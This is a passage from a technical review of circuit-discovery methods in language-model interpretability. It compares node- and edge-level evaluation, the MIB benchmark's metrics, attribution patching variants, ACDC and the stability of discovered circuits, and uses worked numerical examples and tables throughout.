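| Keep every outgoing edge of a retained node | Nodes to edges | *MIB* | A selected component's output matters wherever it can go |
| Keep a node if any of its edges survives | Edges to nodes | ACDC, if the node still connects to the output | One surviving connection is enough for membership |
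| Add up the absolute scores of a node's edges | Edges to nodes | Zhang and colleagues, for EAP | Edge scores can be added, and their signs do not matter |

A made-up graph shows how the two rules for turning nodes into edges differ. It has four nodes, A, B, C and D, in that order, and each node has an edge to every later one, which makes six edges. D is the output. The true circuit is A → B → D, so it contains two of the six edges.

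Suppose a method selects the nodes A, B and D. This is a perfect result at the node level, because the method found all three members and left out C. Converting it to edges gives:

| Edge | In the true circuit? | Keeping edges between retained nodes | Keeping all outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| A → C | No | Dropped | Kept |
| A → D | No | Kept | Kept |
| B → C | No | Dropped | Kept |
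| B → D | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| C → D | No | Dropped | Dropped |

Both conversions include the two correct edges, but keeping edges between retained nodes adds one of the four false edges, and keeping all outgoing edges adds three. The false-positive rate is 0% for nodes and 25% or 75% for edges, depending on the conversion. If the method returned only this circuit, Conmy and colleagues' pessimistic calculation would give an edge AUC of 0.75 or 0.25, respectively.

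Yet the two converted circuits behave identically. They differ only in the edges A → C and B → C. When the researcher runs either circuit, they replace C's output with a corrupted value, so nothing that C receives can affect D. More generally, the rules lead to the same computation if the output counts as a retained node, but they give different counts of the circuit's edges and of how many are wrong.

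A paper's wording can also make it hard to tell which rule its authors used. Conmy and colleagues tested the eight published Docstring heads in a circuit of 464 edges, which they describe as including all connections between those heads. But in this model, which has four layers of eight heads each, 69 edges connect the published heads to one another. Adding the edges from the token vectors, the edges to the output and the links inside the heads raises the total only to 125.

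The outgoing-edge rule fits much better. The eight heads have 344 outgoing edges and together contain 24 internal links. Another 96 edges run from the token vectors to the inputs of all the model's heads, bringing the total to exactly 464. Converting the heads this way therefore gives a circuit more than 12 times as large as the published list of 37 edges.

### The cost of a node in edges

*MIB* has to compare circuits made of nodes, edges and even single neurons, so it needs a common measure of size. Its outgoing-edge rule extends to parts of a node: if a circuit contains only some of a node's neurons, the node's edges count in proportion. The weighted edge count is:

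$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

In this formula, *C* is the circuit, *u* and *v* are the nodes at the two ends of an edge, *N_u* is the set of neurons in *u*, and *N_C* is the set of neurons in the circuit. A neuron here is any single dimension of a node's output vector. Dividing the count by the number of edges in the whole model gives the circuit's size as a share of the model.

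In the simpler graph of GPT-2 small, a head in layer 5 has 80 outgoing edges, so including the whole head adds 80 to the count. Including only 192 of its 768 output dimensions adds a quarter as much, or 20. In a circuit of edges, keeping only one of the head's outgoing edges, with all 768 dimensions, adds 1.

The formula weights every neuron equally. If a single dimension carried that head's whole signal to later components, including it would add only 80/768, or about 0.1, to the count, although the circuit would have everything it needed from the head. The count measures how much of the network a circuit includes, not how much of the signal it captures.

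The cost of a head also depends heavily on its layer:

| Head's layer in GPT-2 small | Outgoing edges | Share of the model's 11,611 edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 1.25% |
| 2 | 119 | 1.02% |
| 5 | 80 | 0.69% |
| 11 | 2 | 0.02% |

At a size limit of 1%, which allows 116 edges, a circuit of whole nodes cannot include any head from layers 0, 1 or 2. That rules out head 2 in layer 2, one of the Previous Token Heads in the IOI circuit, however high its score. A circuit of edges could include only the one or two connections from that head that matter.

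The weighted edge count makes different kinds of circuit comparable in size by counting every connection that a circuit's nodes could use. *MIB* gives this as the likely reason that circuits of nodes do poorly in its tests. Some of the counted edges do nothing, like A → C in the four-node example, because their receivers are outside the circuit. A poor score at a small size can therefore result from how size is measured as well as from how the nodes are ranked.

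### Turning edges back into nodes

Keeping a node if any of its edges survives can turn a low error rate for edges into a high one for nodes, because one wrongly kept edge is enough to include the node. In the simpler graph of GPT-2 small, every head has 146 incoming and outgoing edges in total, whatever its layer. If each edge of an irrelevant head had an independent 1% chance of surviving by mistake, the head would have a 77% chance of keeping at least one edge and joining the circuit.

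Removing dead ends, as ACDC does, reduces this problem. For the IOI circuit with nine heads, Conmy and colleagues also removed every edge that was not on a path from the input. This changes which heads appear in the diagram, and so which heads a node-level comparison would count. With corrupted activations, it does not change the result, because a component that receives only corrupted inputs produces its corrupted output anyway.

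The conversion can also hide mistakes about connections. In the four-node example, an edge method might return A → B, B → D and the false edge A → D. Its node-level result would be perfect, because A and D already belong to the circuit.

Adding up absolute edge scores avoids depending on a single surviving edge, but it can rank a head with many weak edges above a head with one strong edge. Suppose one of head P's edges scores 0.5 and the rest score 0, while each of head Q's 146 edges scores 0.01. P's total is 0.5 and Q's is 1.46, so Q ranks higher. If the researcher instead kept edges above 0.1 and any node with a surviving edge, P would be in the circuit and Q would not.

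The sum also differs from a node's own attribution score, which keeps the signs and covers only outgoing edges. Zhang and colleagues' sum also includes incoming edges, so every edge counts once for its sender and once for its receiver. A researcher who reports a head score for EAP therefore needs to say how they calculated it.

The same uncertainty affects the faithfulness comparison between EAP and the code method. O'Neill and Bui ran EAP in a mode that prunes edges but do not explain how they matched a set of edges to a number of heads. If EAP's circuits kept only selected edges, the circuits made of heads had an advantage, because each head kept all of its connections.

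### How reference edge sets were built

Reference circuits have also been converted. The original IOI diagram has arrows between kinds of heads, such as S-Inhibition Heads and Name Mover Heads. Each arrow shows whether the signal enters through the query or the key and value.

Conmy and colleagues turned these arrows into a list of edges. The arrow from the four S-Inhibition Heads to the queries of the three Name Mover Heads became 12 edges, one for each pair of heads. Wang and colleagues had found this link by treating the queries of the Name Mover Heads as a single receiver. The evidence for the 12 edges therefore comes from the heads as a group, and some individual edges could be unimportant.

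The reason to add some connections to the MLPs as well was that path patching had allowed signals to travel from one head to another through an MLP. But many were added. A Name Mover Head in layer 9 has 27 edges from MLPs, because it can read from nine earlier MLPs through each of its three inputs, and only four from the S-Inhibition Heads. A method that finds every important connection between heads can therefore still miss much of this reference.

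For Greater-Than, Conmy and colleagues connected the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 to one another because the original diagram groups them. They did not connect attention heads within the same group, but they included the query, key and value connections between any heads that the diagram links.

Docstring is different because Heimersheim and Janiak had suggested specific edges, but they had no software for testing individual edges, so they tested only the set of heads. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the edges from Heimersheim and Janiak's description. The original analysis also treated a head's output at each token position separately, which showed that head 4 in layer 1 does two jobs at different positions. The edge list merges the positions, so a method that found only one of those jobs could still get credit for the head.

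Geng and colleagues use the same three published circuits but report fewer edges:

| Task | Conmy and colleagues | Geng and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 963 | 78 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 235 | 27 |
| Docstring | 37 | 24 | 13 |

The difference probably comes from how links are counted. The graph behind the larger counts includes links inside each head, from the query, key and value to the head's output. At three links per head, this adds 78 for the IOI circuit's 26 heads and 27 for the Greater-Than circuit's nine. The Docstring circuit uses only some of its heads' inputs, so a difference of 13 is also plausible.

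If so, the two lists describe the same circuits but would give different scores. About 7.5% of the 1,041 edges in the IOI reference are links inside heads. A method that keeps a whole head gets three of these right without identifying any connection between components, so recall measures something slightly different under the two counts.

Geng and colleagues avoid some of these problems by not converting every circuit. For acronym prediction in GPT-2 small, one of their tasks, the published circuit consists of eight heads. They leave it as heads and compare it only with other sets of eight heads. They warn that a head in one task and an edge in another are not interchangeable units.

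### A check on models with known circuits

Geng and colleagues did have to convert nodes into edges for InterpBench, because the benchmark runs its built-in circuits by keeping whole nodes, while their software runs circuits of edges. Copying only the edges listed in the benchmark's graph can leave out contributions that a node makes when the benchmark runs it. They therefore kept every outgoing edge of each retained node and replaced the outputs of all other nodes.

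They then checked whether the converted circuits behaved like the originals, using two sets of 100 prompts and resampling, mean and zero ablation. In all ten models they went on to use, the two versions gave the same answer at every position scored, and their logits differed by less than 8 × 10⁻¹³. They left out one further model, for an IOI task, because they could not resolve its conversion.

The converted circuits are much larger than the lists they came from:

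| InterpBench task | Edges listed in the graph | Edges after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 30 | 587 |
| 2 | 14 | 177 |
| 97 | 20 | 127 |
| 25 | 10 | 72 |

Across the ten models, the conversion multiplied the number of edges by 6 to 20. The check shows that keeping all outgoing edges is enough to reproduce the original behaviour, but not that all 587 edges in task 113 are necessary, because some lead to nodes whose outputs the researchers replaced. Keeping only the edges between retained nodes and the edges from those nodes to the output should produce the same behaviour.

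The conversion also matters when researchers use InterpBench to score edges. Training for these models swaps the activations of whole components, so it constrains the connections between them only indirectly. A retained node may send a useful signal, or even a constant one, along an edge that the graph does not list. A test that counts only the listed edges as correct would then penalise a method for keeping a connection that the model uses.

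## How much do results change when a circuit is tested as edges instead of nodes?

Researchers have compared nodes with edges in two ways. Some search for a circuit of nodes and a circuit of edges, then compare how well each preserves the behaviour. Others test a single circuit twice, once keeping every outgoing edge of its nodes (source-level evaluation) and once keeping only the selected edges (edge-level evaluation). The differences can be very large, but some favour nodes and others favour edges.

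### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* makes the first kind of comparison on four tasks:

- IOI
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt has already stated
- ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy part and a harder part

The five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small transformer trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Not every model can do every task. For example, GPT-2 small answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly, so the benchmark uses it only for IOI.

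The task metric *m* is the logit difference between the right answer to the clean prompt and the right answer to the corrupted one. If *N* is the full model, *C* the circuit and ∅ the model with everything ablated, the faithfulness of the circuit is:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 for the full model and −3 with everything ablated. A circuit with a logit difference of 1.5 has a faithfulness of 4.5/6, or 0.75. A circuit with a logit difference of 4 has a faithfulness of 7/6, or about 1.17, which is above 1 because the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

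Whether 1.17 is better than 1 depends on what the circuit is for, so *MIB* reports two scores. Both cover circuits of many sizes, where *k* is the circuit's share of the model's edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far their performance is from the full model's in either direction, so 0 is best. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.5 at half of all sizes and 1.5 at the other half, its CPR would be 1, the same as for a perfect match at every size, but its CMD would be 0.5. The benchmark therefore picks edges by signed importance score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

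In practice, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes and joins the points with straight lines. The sizes are unevenly spaced, so the large circuits account for most of the area:

| Circuit size, as a share of the model | Weight in CPR and CMD |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% together | 1.4% |
| 2% and 5% together | 6% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

The whole model always has a faithfulness of 1, so a method whose smaller circuits all had a faithfulness of 0 would still have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random scores get exactly these values on IOI in GPT-2 small. But a method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 5%, and 1 from 10% upwards, would have a CMD of only 0.07. Most published circuits contain less than 5% of the model's edges, so a good CMD is weak evidence that a method finds circuits of that size well.

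### Scoring nodes and scoring edges

Attribution patching did better with edges than with nodes in all 11 combinations of model and task, with or without integrated gradients. These are some of the CMD scores, where lower is better:

| Model and task | Nodes | Edges (EAP) | Nodes, integrated gradients | Edges, EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
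| Llama-3.1, IOI | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1, colour questions | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1, easy ARC | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges toward circuit size, which probably explains part of this gap, as *MIB* suggests, but not all of it. Integrated gradients lowered the node score on GPT-2 small from 0.38 to 0.27 without changing how many edges each node counts as, so some of the gap came from poor ranking. On the model with a known circuit, the benchmark reports an AUC over edges, which doesn't penalize size. Node attribution scored 0.30 there, worse than random scores (0.44), while EAP scored 0.73. A node's score can't separate its important edges from its unimportant ones, which would lower this AUC.

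On some tasks, node circuits had a higher CPR than edge circuits. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1, node attribution had a CPR of 1.69, or 1.87 with integrated gradients, compared with 1.00 for EAP and 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs. The node scores are well above 1, which means that these circuits outperform the full model, perhaps because they leave out parts that work against the right answer. The test set has only 50 questions, but the result held on the organisers' private set of another 50.

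The "nodes" in these experiments are individual neurons, meaning single dimensions of a component's output vector, rather than whole heads. *MIB* scored neurons because a single head or MLP would often exceed the smallest size limits and leave the circuit empty. A signal that a head writes in one direction may be spread over hundreds of these dimensions, and a circuit that keeps only some of them would distort it. The gap between 0.38 and 0.03 is therefore between neurons and edges. It doesn't show how a list of whole heads, such as the one O'Neill and Bui's method produces, would compare.

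### Exact patching and combined methods

EAP estimates the effect of patching each edge, and measuring that effect exactly did not always give better results. Exact patching did better than EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small, where its CMD was 0.02 and its CPR was 2.30, the highest of any method. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, however, its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.15 for EAP and 0.01 for EAP-IG-activations. On the model with a known circuit, its AUC was 0.28, again below random.

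One possible reason is that *MIB* ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow. Another is that exact patching, like EAP, scores each edge separately. Uniform Gradient Sampling avoids this problem by training a mask over all edges at once, but it did not come first either. Its CMD was 0.03 on IOI in both GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, and 0.20 on the colour questions in Qwen-2.5, where EAP had 0.07.

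The replacement value mattered about as much as the choice between nodes and edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it estimated the effect of patching from a corrupted prompt, 0.29 with mean ablation, and 0.30 with optimal ablation. The benchmark always tests circuits with corrupted activations, so a method that uses the same activations in its search has an advantage.

Arad and colleagues report that three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods to the 2025 shared task, which used the same benchmark, and that combining methods brought notable gains over single methods. One team merged the edge scores of several methods by taking their average, minimum or maximum. It also used scores from EAP-IG, a fast method that scores edges separately, as the starting point for Edge Pruning, a slower method that trains edges together. Merging the resulting scores with those of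 the other methods worked best.

### Published circuits tested both ways

Miller and colleagues asked what happens to a published circuit's faithfulness when only the test changes. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in place of an activation
- whether to treat token positions separately
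- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues describe the IOI circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating the nodes outside it. In that test, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the percentages were substantially higher. The test that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis ablates edges at the token positions they specify, and there the median percentage was well over 100%.

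An edge-level test keeps less of the model, but it can produce a higher logit difference if the discarded edges were lowering it. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference through one edge and subtracts 1 through another, and nothing else affects the answer. The full model's logit difference is then 2. A circuit with only the first edge recovers 150% of that in an edge-level test and 100% in a source-level test, which restores the second edge. If the second edge had added 1 instead, the same circuit would recover 75% in the edge-level test and still 100% in the source-level test.

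Miller and colleagues found that the Docstring circuit did much better in edge-level tests with mean ablation than with corrupted activations (resampling). Heimersheim and Janiak had used resampling on nodes. They might have trusted their circuit much less if they had resampled edges instead, and more if they had mean-ablated edges.

The replacement value again made a large difference in a Pythia-2.8B circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays. Guessing among the three possible sports gives 33% accuracy, and mean ablation of the whole model gives roughly the same. Resampling gives 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and so pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

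Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the averages hid. On IOI, the circuit recovered consistently more of the logit difference when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. A few prompts gave scores of tens of thousands of percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than dividing one average by the other, as Wang and colleagues did.

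A reference circuit also needs to match the search method it is used to test. In the Tracr model that computes the share of "x" tokens, one edge carries only information about token positions, so it matters under zero ablation but not under resampling. Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues counted only the edges that matter under resampling, and they changed HISP and Subnetwork Probing to score edges directly. With these changes, those two methods and ACDC all recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly.

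They recommend testing a circuit at the same level of detail its discoverers used, so a circuit defined as a set of edges would be tested as edges, and one defined at particular token positions would be tested at those positions. They think the other choices often have no single right answer, because the ablation helps define the task.

### Separate token positions

Most automated methods make one decision about each edge and apply it at every token, although an edge can matter at one token and not at another. Miller and colleagues found that separating token positions had a large effect on both the IOI and Docstring circuits. On IOI, scores were consistently lower when they treated all positions alike than when they followed the positions in the published circuit. On Docstring, following the published positions gave low scores, which suggests that the circuit also matters at tokens that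 Heimersheim and Janiak had not listed.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) extends EAP to score each edge separately at each token position. Because prompts often differ in length, the method groups tokens into spans that play the same role, such as the subject of a sentence, and matches the spans across prompts. The resulting circuits balance size and faithfulness better than circuits that ignore position. The paper also reports that ignoring position lowers both recall and precision. Recall falls because opposite scores at different tokens can cancel out when added, so an important edge may be dropped. Precision falls because a method that keeps an edge for its score at one token also keeps it at all the others.

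### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of source-level and edge-level tests. To test whether circuits that look different also work differently, they kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were.

In their copying task, the prompt has five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones, which removes the clue to the target. They sorted words into bands by how often they occur in The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and matched the bands for word length. Each circuit came from one of four frequency bands or from a control condition that mixed them.

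Running ACDC on five Pythia models, under all five conditions and with three separately generated sets of prompts each, produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU hours, including the search for suitable thresholds. Every circuit did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and removing a circuit's edges from the model reduced accuracy to almost zero.

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined edges, but two from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from rerunning the search on new prompts. The gap between same-band and different-band overlap was real but small in all five models, at 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

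Circuits also worked on words other than those used to find them. On average, accuracy was at most three percentage points lower on the other conditions than on a circuit's own. The exception was Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two higher-frequency bands were right only 71.7% of the time on words from the two lower bands. The circuits from those lower bands reached 79.9% and 85.9% on their own words. The lower-band circuits were larger, which probably explains why they worked better on higher-band words than the higher-band circuits did on lower-band words. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for the overall pattern of differences in structure without matching differences in function.

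To find out what the differing edges do, they started with the core (the edges that appear under all five conditions) and added one band's remaining edges. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band.

That result is weaker than it sounds. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as unique to one condition, but in every model the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. They also report that edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, including many shared by three or four conditions, which would be expected to help on other bands. The accuracy of complete circuits on other bands is better evidence, as is their finding that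 in the four larger models, the edges found under at least three conditions recover at least 99% of the gap.

### A gap of 85 points

The difference between the two kinds of test was largest for the core:

| Model | Share of edges in full circuits | Accuracy of full model | Full circuits, edge-level | Core, edge-level | Core, source-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 49.4% | 41.7% | 29.5% | 51.3% |
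| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 95.9% | 92.2% | 61.8% | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 51.4% | 98.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 98.7% | 93.1% | 41.7% | 99.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 97.9% | 87.9% | 12.4% | 97.4% |

In Pythia-1.4B, the core edges alone give the right answer 12.4% of the time. Keeping every outgoing edge of the nodes that send the core edges raises accuracy by 85 points, nearly matching the full model. This source-level test restores a large part of the network, because the core includes between 48% and 91% of the nodes in the circuits, depending on the model.

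The 85-point difference shows how much a source-level test can overstate the accuracy of an incomplete circuit, but it isn't typical of ACDC circuits. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B are right 87.9% of the time in an edge-level test, about ten points below the whole model, so a source-level test can't raise their accuracy much.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level tests as the main measure of faithfulness, with source-level results as an upper bound. That bound does not hold for every metric, because the edge-level score was higher in the IOI results from Miller and colleagues. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but a circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's when a test cuts connections that oppose the right answer.

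### Would the tests have detected a real difference?

A finding that circuits do the same thing is only convincing if the method could have detected a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy what followed the last word's earlier occurrence, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

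Seven of ten small transformers learned both rules in training. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the last three of the four layers broke the copying but not the table, and ablating the MLPs did the reverse. This confirmed, before any search for circuits, that these six models used different parts for the two rules.

Across these six models, two ACDC circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges on average, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other, where their gain was −6% of the gain on their own rule. So the procedure can detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, but it may miss less distinct ones in ordinary language models, where the same heads might take part in both mechanisms.

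Results were similar for another 75 circuits from a second task, subject–verb agreement, where 94% to 99% of the gain carried over to other bands. But Bayat Makou and colleagues did not repeat the source-level test on this task, so the evidence for the 85-point gap comes from one artificial task in one family of models.

The circuits also ignore token positions, so the transfer test would not reveal whether two bands use the same edge at different tokens. When EAP-IG scores were computed separately for each position, bands differed slightly but consistently in where the edges mattered. Adding up each edge's scores over positions cancelled between 7% and 13% of their total size. The transfer test could also miss a same-band advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

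### Why EAP-IG ranks first in one study and fails in another

*MIB* found that EAP-IG-inputs performed best overall. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried EAP-IG, keeping as many edges as the matching ACDC circuit had, and got far worse results than with ACDC:

| Model | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG, same size | EAP-IG, larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 24% | 36% at 1.5 times the size |
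| Pythia-160M | 92% | 15% | 49% at 2 times |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 9% | 58% at 3 times |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 6% | 58% at 3 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 2% | 60% at 5 times |

In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC's. This does not strictly contradict *MIB*, where EAP-IG came first, because *MIB* did not test ACDC. It is still surprising that the best method in *MIB* did so poorly here.

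Circuit size explains some of this. ACDC's circuits in Pythia-1.4B contain 2.8% of the edges, and CMD gives only 3.4% of its weight to sizes up to 2%. EAP-IG could therefore score 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small even if its circuits recovered nothing at those sizes. But size can't explain the result for Pythia-160M, where EAP-IG reached only 15% accuracy with about 12% of the edges. Failure at every size up to 10% would give a CMD of about 0.15, and EAP-IG-inputs did better than that in ten of the benchmark's 11 combinations, so in those ten it can't have failed at every size up to 10%.

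The metrics also differ, since *MIB* compares the logits of two answers, while the copying task counts a prediction as correct only if the target has the highest logit in the vocabulary. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a logit of 12, the chosen wrong answer 9 and an unrelated token 13. If the full model's logit difference is also 3, the circuit's faithfulness is a perfect 1, but its accuracy on that prompt is 0. So a circuit's accuracy can drop suddenly even when its logit difference is close to the full model's.

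Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the failure to selecting EAP-IG's top-scoring edges, which can produce fragments that don't connect the input to the output. However, *MIB* selected EAP-IG's edges in the same way, so this can explain the difference only if disconnected edges do more harm on the copying task. They might, because copying requires one head to mark the previous token and a later head to use that mark, and a circuit missing either step fails. Pythia models may also have many interchangeable routes for copying. ACDC measures each edge with the earlier removals still in place, so it is more likely to keep at least one complete route.

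The choice of circuit size also favoured ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues set ACDC's thresholds to find small circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the control condition, then gave EAP-IG the same number of edges. Comparing the methods across a range of sizes, with both metrics on both tasks, would show how much of the gap comes from the methods themselves.

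## Do different runs and scores agree on which components belong?

ACDC and EAP-IG can select very different edges for the same task. Rerunning a single method with new prompts, a different setting or another random starting point can also produce a different circuit.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either:

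$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of yes-or-no decisions and corrects for chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of decisions that match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, then:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a model has 20 edges. One run keeps edges 1 to 4 and another keeps edges 3 to 6. Together they keep six different edges and share two of them, so the Jaccard index is 2/6, or 0.33. Both runs also leave out the other 14 edges, so they agree on 16 of the 20 edges, or 80%. Two runs that each kept four edges at random would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of edges on average. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

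The percentage of edges that two circuits both include or both exclude, if not corrected for chance, is almost useless for comparing real circuits because nearly every edge is outside them. Two random sets of 200 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would match on about 98.8% of edges, but their Jaccard index would be about 0.003.

The Jaccard index depends heavily on the circuits' relative sizes. If one circuit has 10 edges and all of them are in another circuit of 100 edges, the index is only 0.1, even though the smaller circuit could result from a stricter threshold.

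### The same method on new prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate. An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. The method averages each edge's effect over a sample of prompts, and a selection rule uses those averages to determine which edges to include in the circuit.

With exact patching, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts in GPT-2 small was often about half the mean effect on IOI and Greater-Than. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation is therefore real, because an edge can matter more on one prompt than on another, and EAP adds noise to it.

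Averaging over many prompts reduces the variation, but edges near the threshold can still move in and out of the circuit. Suppose an edge's scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Its average over 100 prompts will typically be off by about 0.01. A threshold of 0.05 would almost always include the edge, but a threshold of 0.10 would include it about half the time.

Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits change by running EAP-IG on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One of the three ways they changed the data was bootstrapping, in which they drew prompts at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats, and did this 100 times. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

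| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Surprisingly, redrawing the same prompts (bootstrapping) changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of resampling, because the paraphrasing average leaves out subject–verb agreement and the circuits also differed in quality. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the error was 66% with bootstrapping and 16% with paraphrasing.

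The bootstrapping average also covers very different cases. Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small had a Jaccard index of 1.00, apparently because the method selected only one edge. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the index was 0.34, but the circuits had only about seven edges and disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. Because these circuits were so poor, their instability is weak evidence about how stable good circuits are.

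Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The one-edge circuit would pass, so this standard makes sense only alongside a test of faithfulness.

Another response is to remove the unstable edges. Arad and colleagues report that some edges have positive EAP-IG scores in some samples and negative scores in others. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in the competition they organised, describes a filter that rescores each edge on many bootstrap samples and keeps it only if a confidence interval around its mean score is clearly on one side of zero. The interval is too narrow, however, because the filter divides the standard deviation of the bootstrap scores, which already measures the uncertainty, by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples, so almost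 any edge would pass with enough resampling.

### CEAP

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of EAP-IG's instability to its formula. EAP-IG multiplies its average slope by the total change in the activation, as if the activation moved the same distance at every step. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each slope by the distance the activation moves at that step. With *g* for the slope, *a* for the activation and *K* steps, the two scores are:

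$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 1 and then to 3, and the metric's slope is 2 during the first step and 0 during the second. The metric rises by 2, which matches CEAP's result of 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2, while EAP-IG gives 3/2 × (2 + 0) = 3.

Wu and colleagues prove that if the metric is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching. EAP-IG can get the order wrong. The proof does not cover branches that interact, as redundant heads do.

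Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on three tasks in four models, including GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, but they were not consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues suggest that ablating the excluded edges moves the activations away from the path on which either method calculated its scores, which could cancel out CEAP's advantage.

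### Different templates, different circuits

Even with better scoring, circuits still varied with the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. Circuits for IOI and Greater-Than also depended on the template. The IOI result fits the two groups of IOI circuits that Franco and colleagues found with ACC++.

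Some of these templates arguably pose different tasks. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", the verb has to agree with the first noun, but after "The teachers the parent", it has to agree with the second. A model could need different attention heads to find the right noun in each case.

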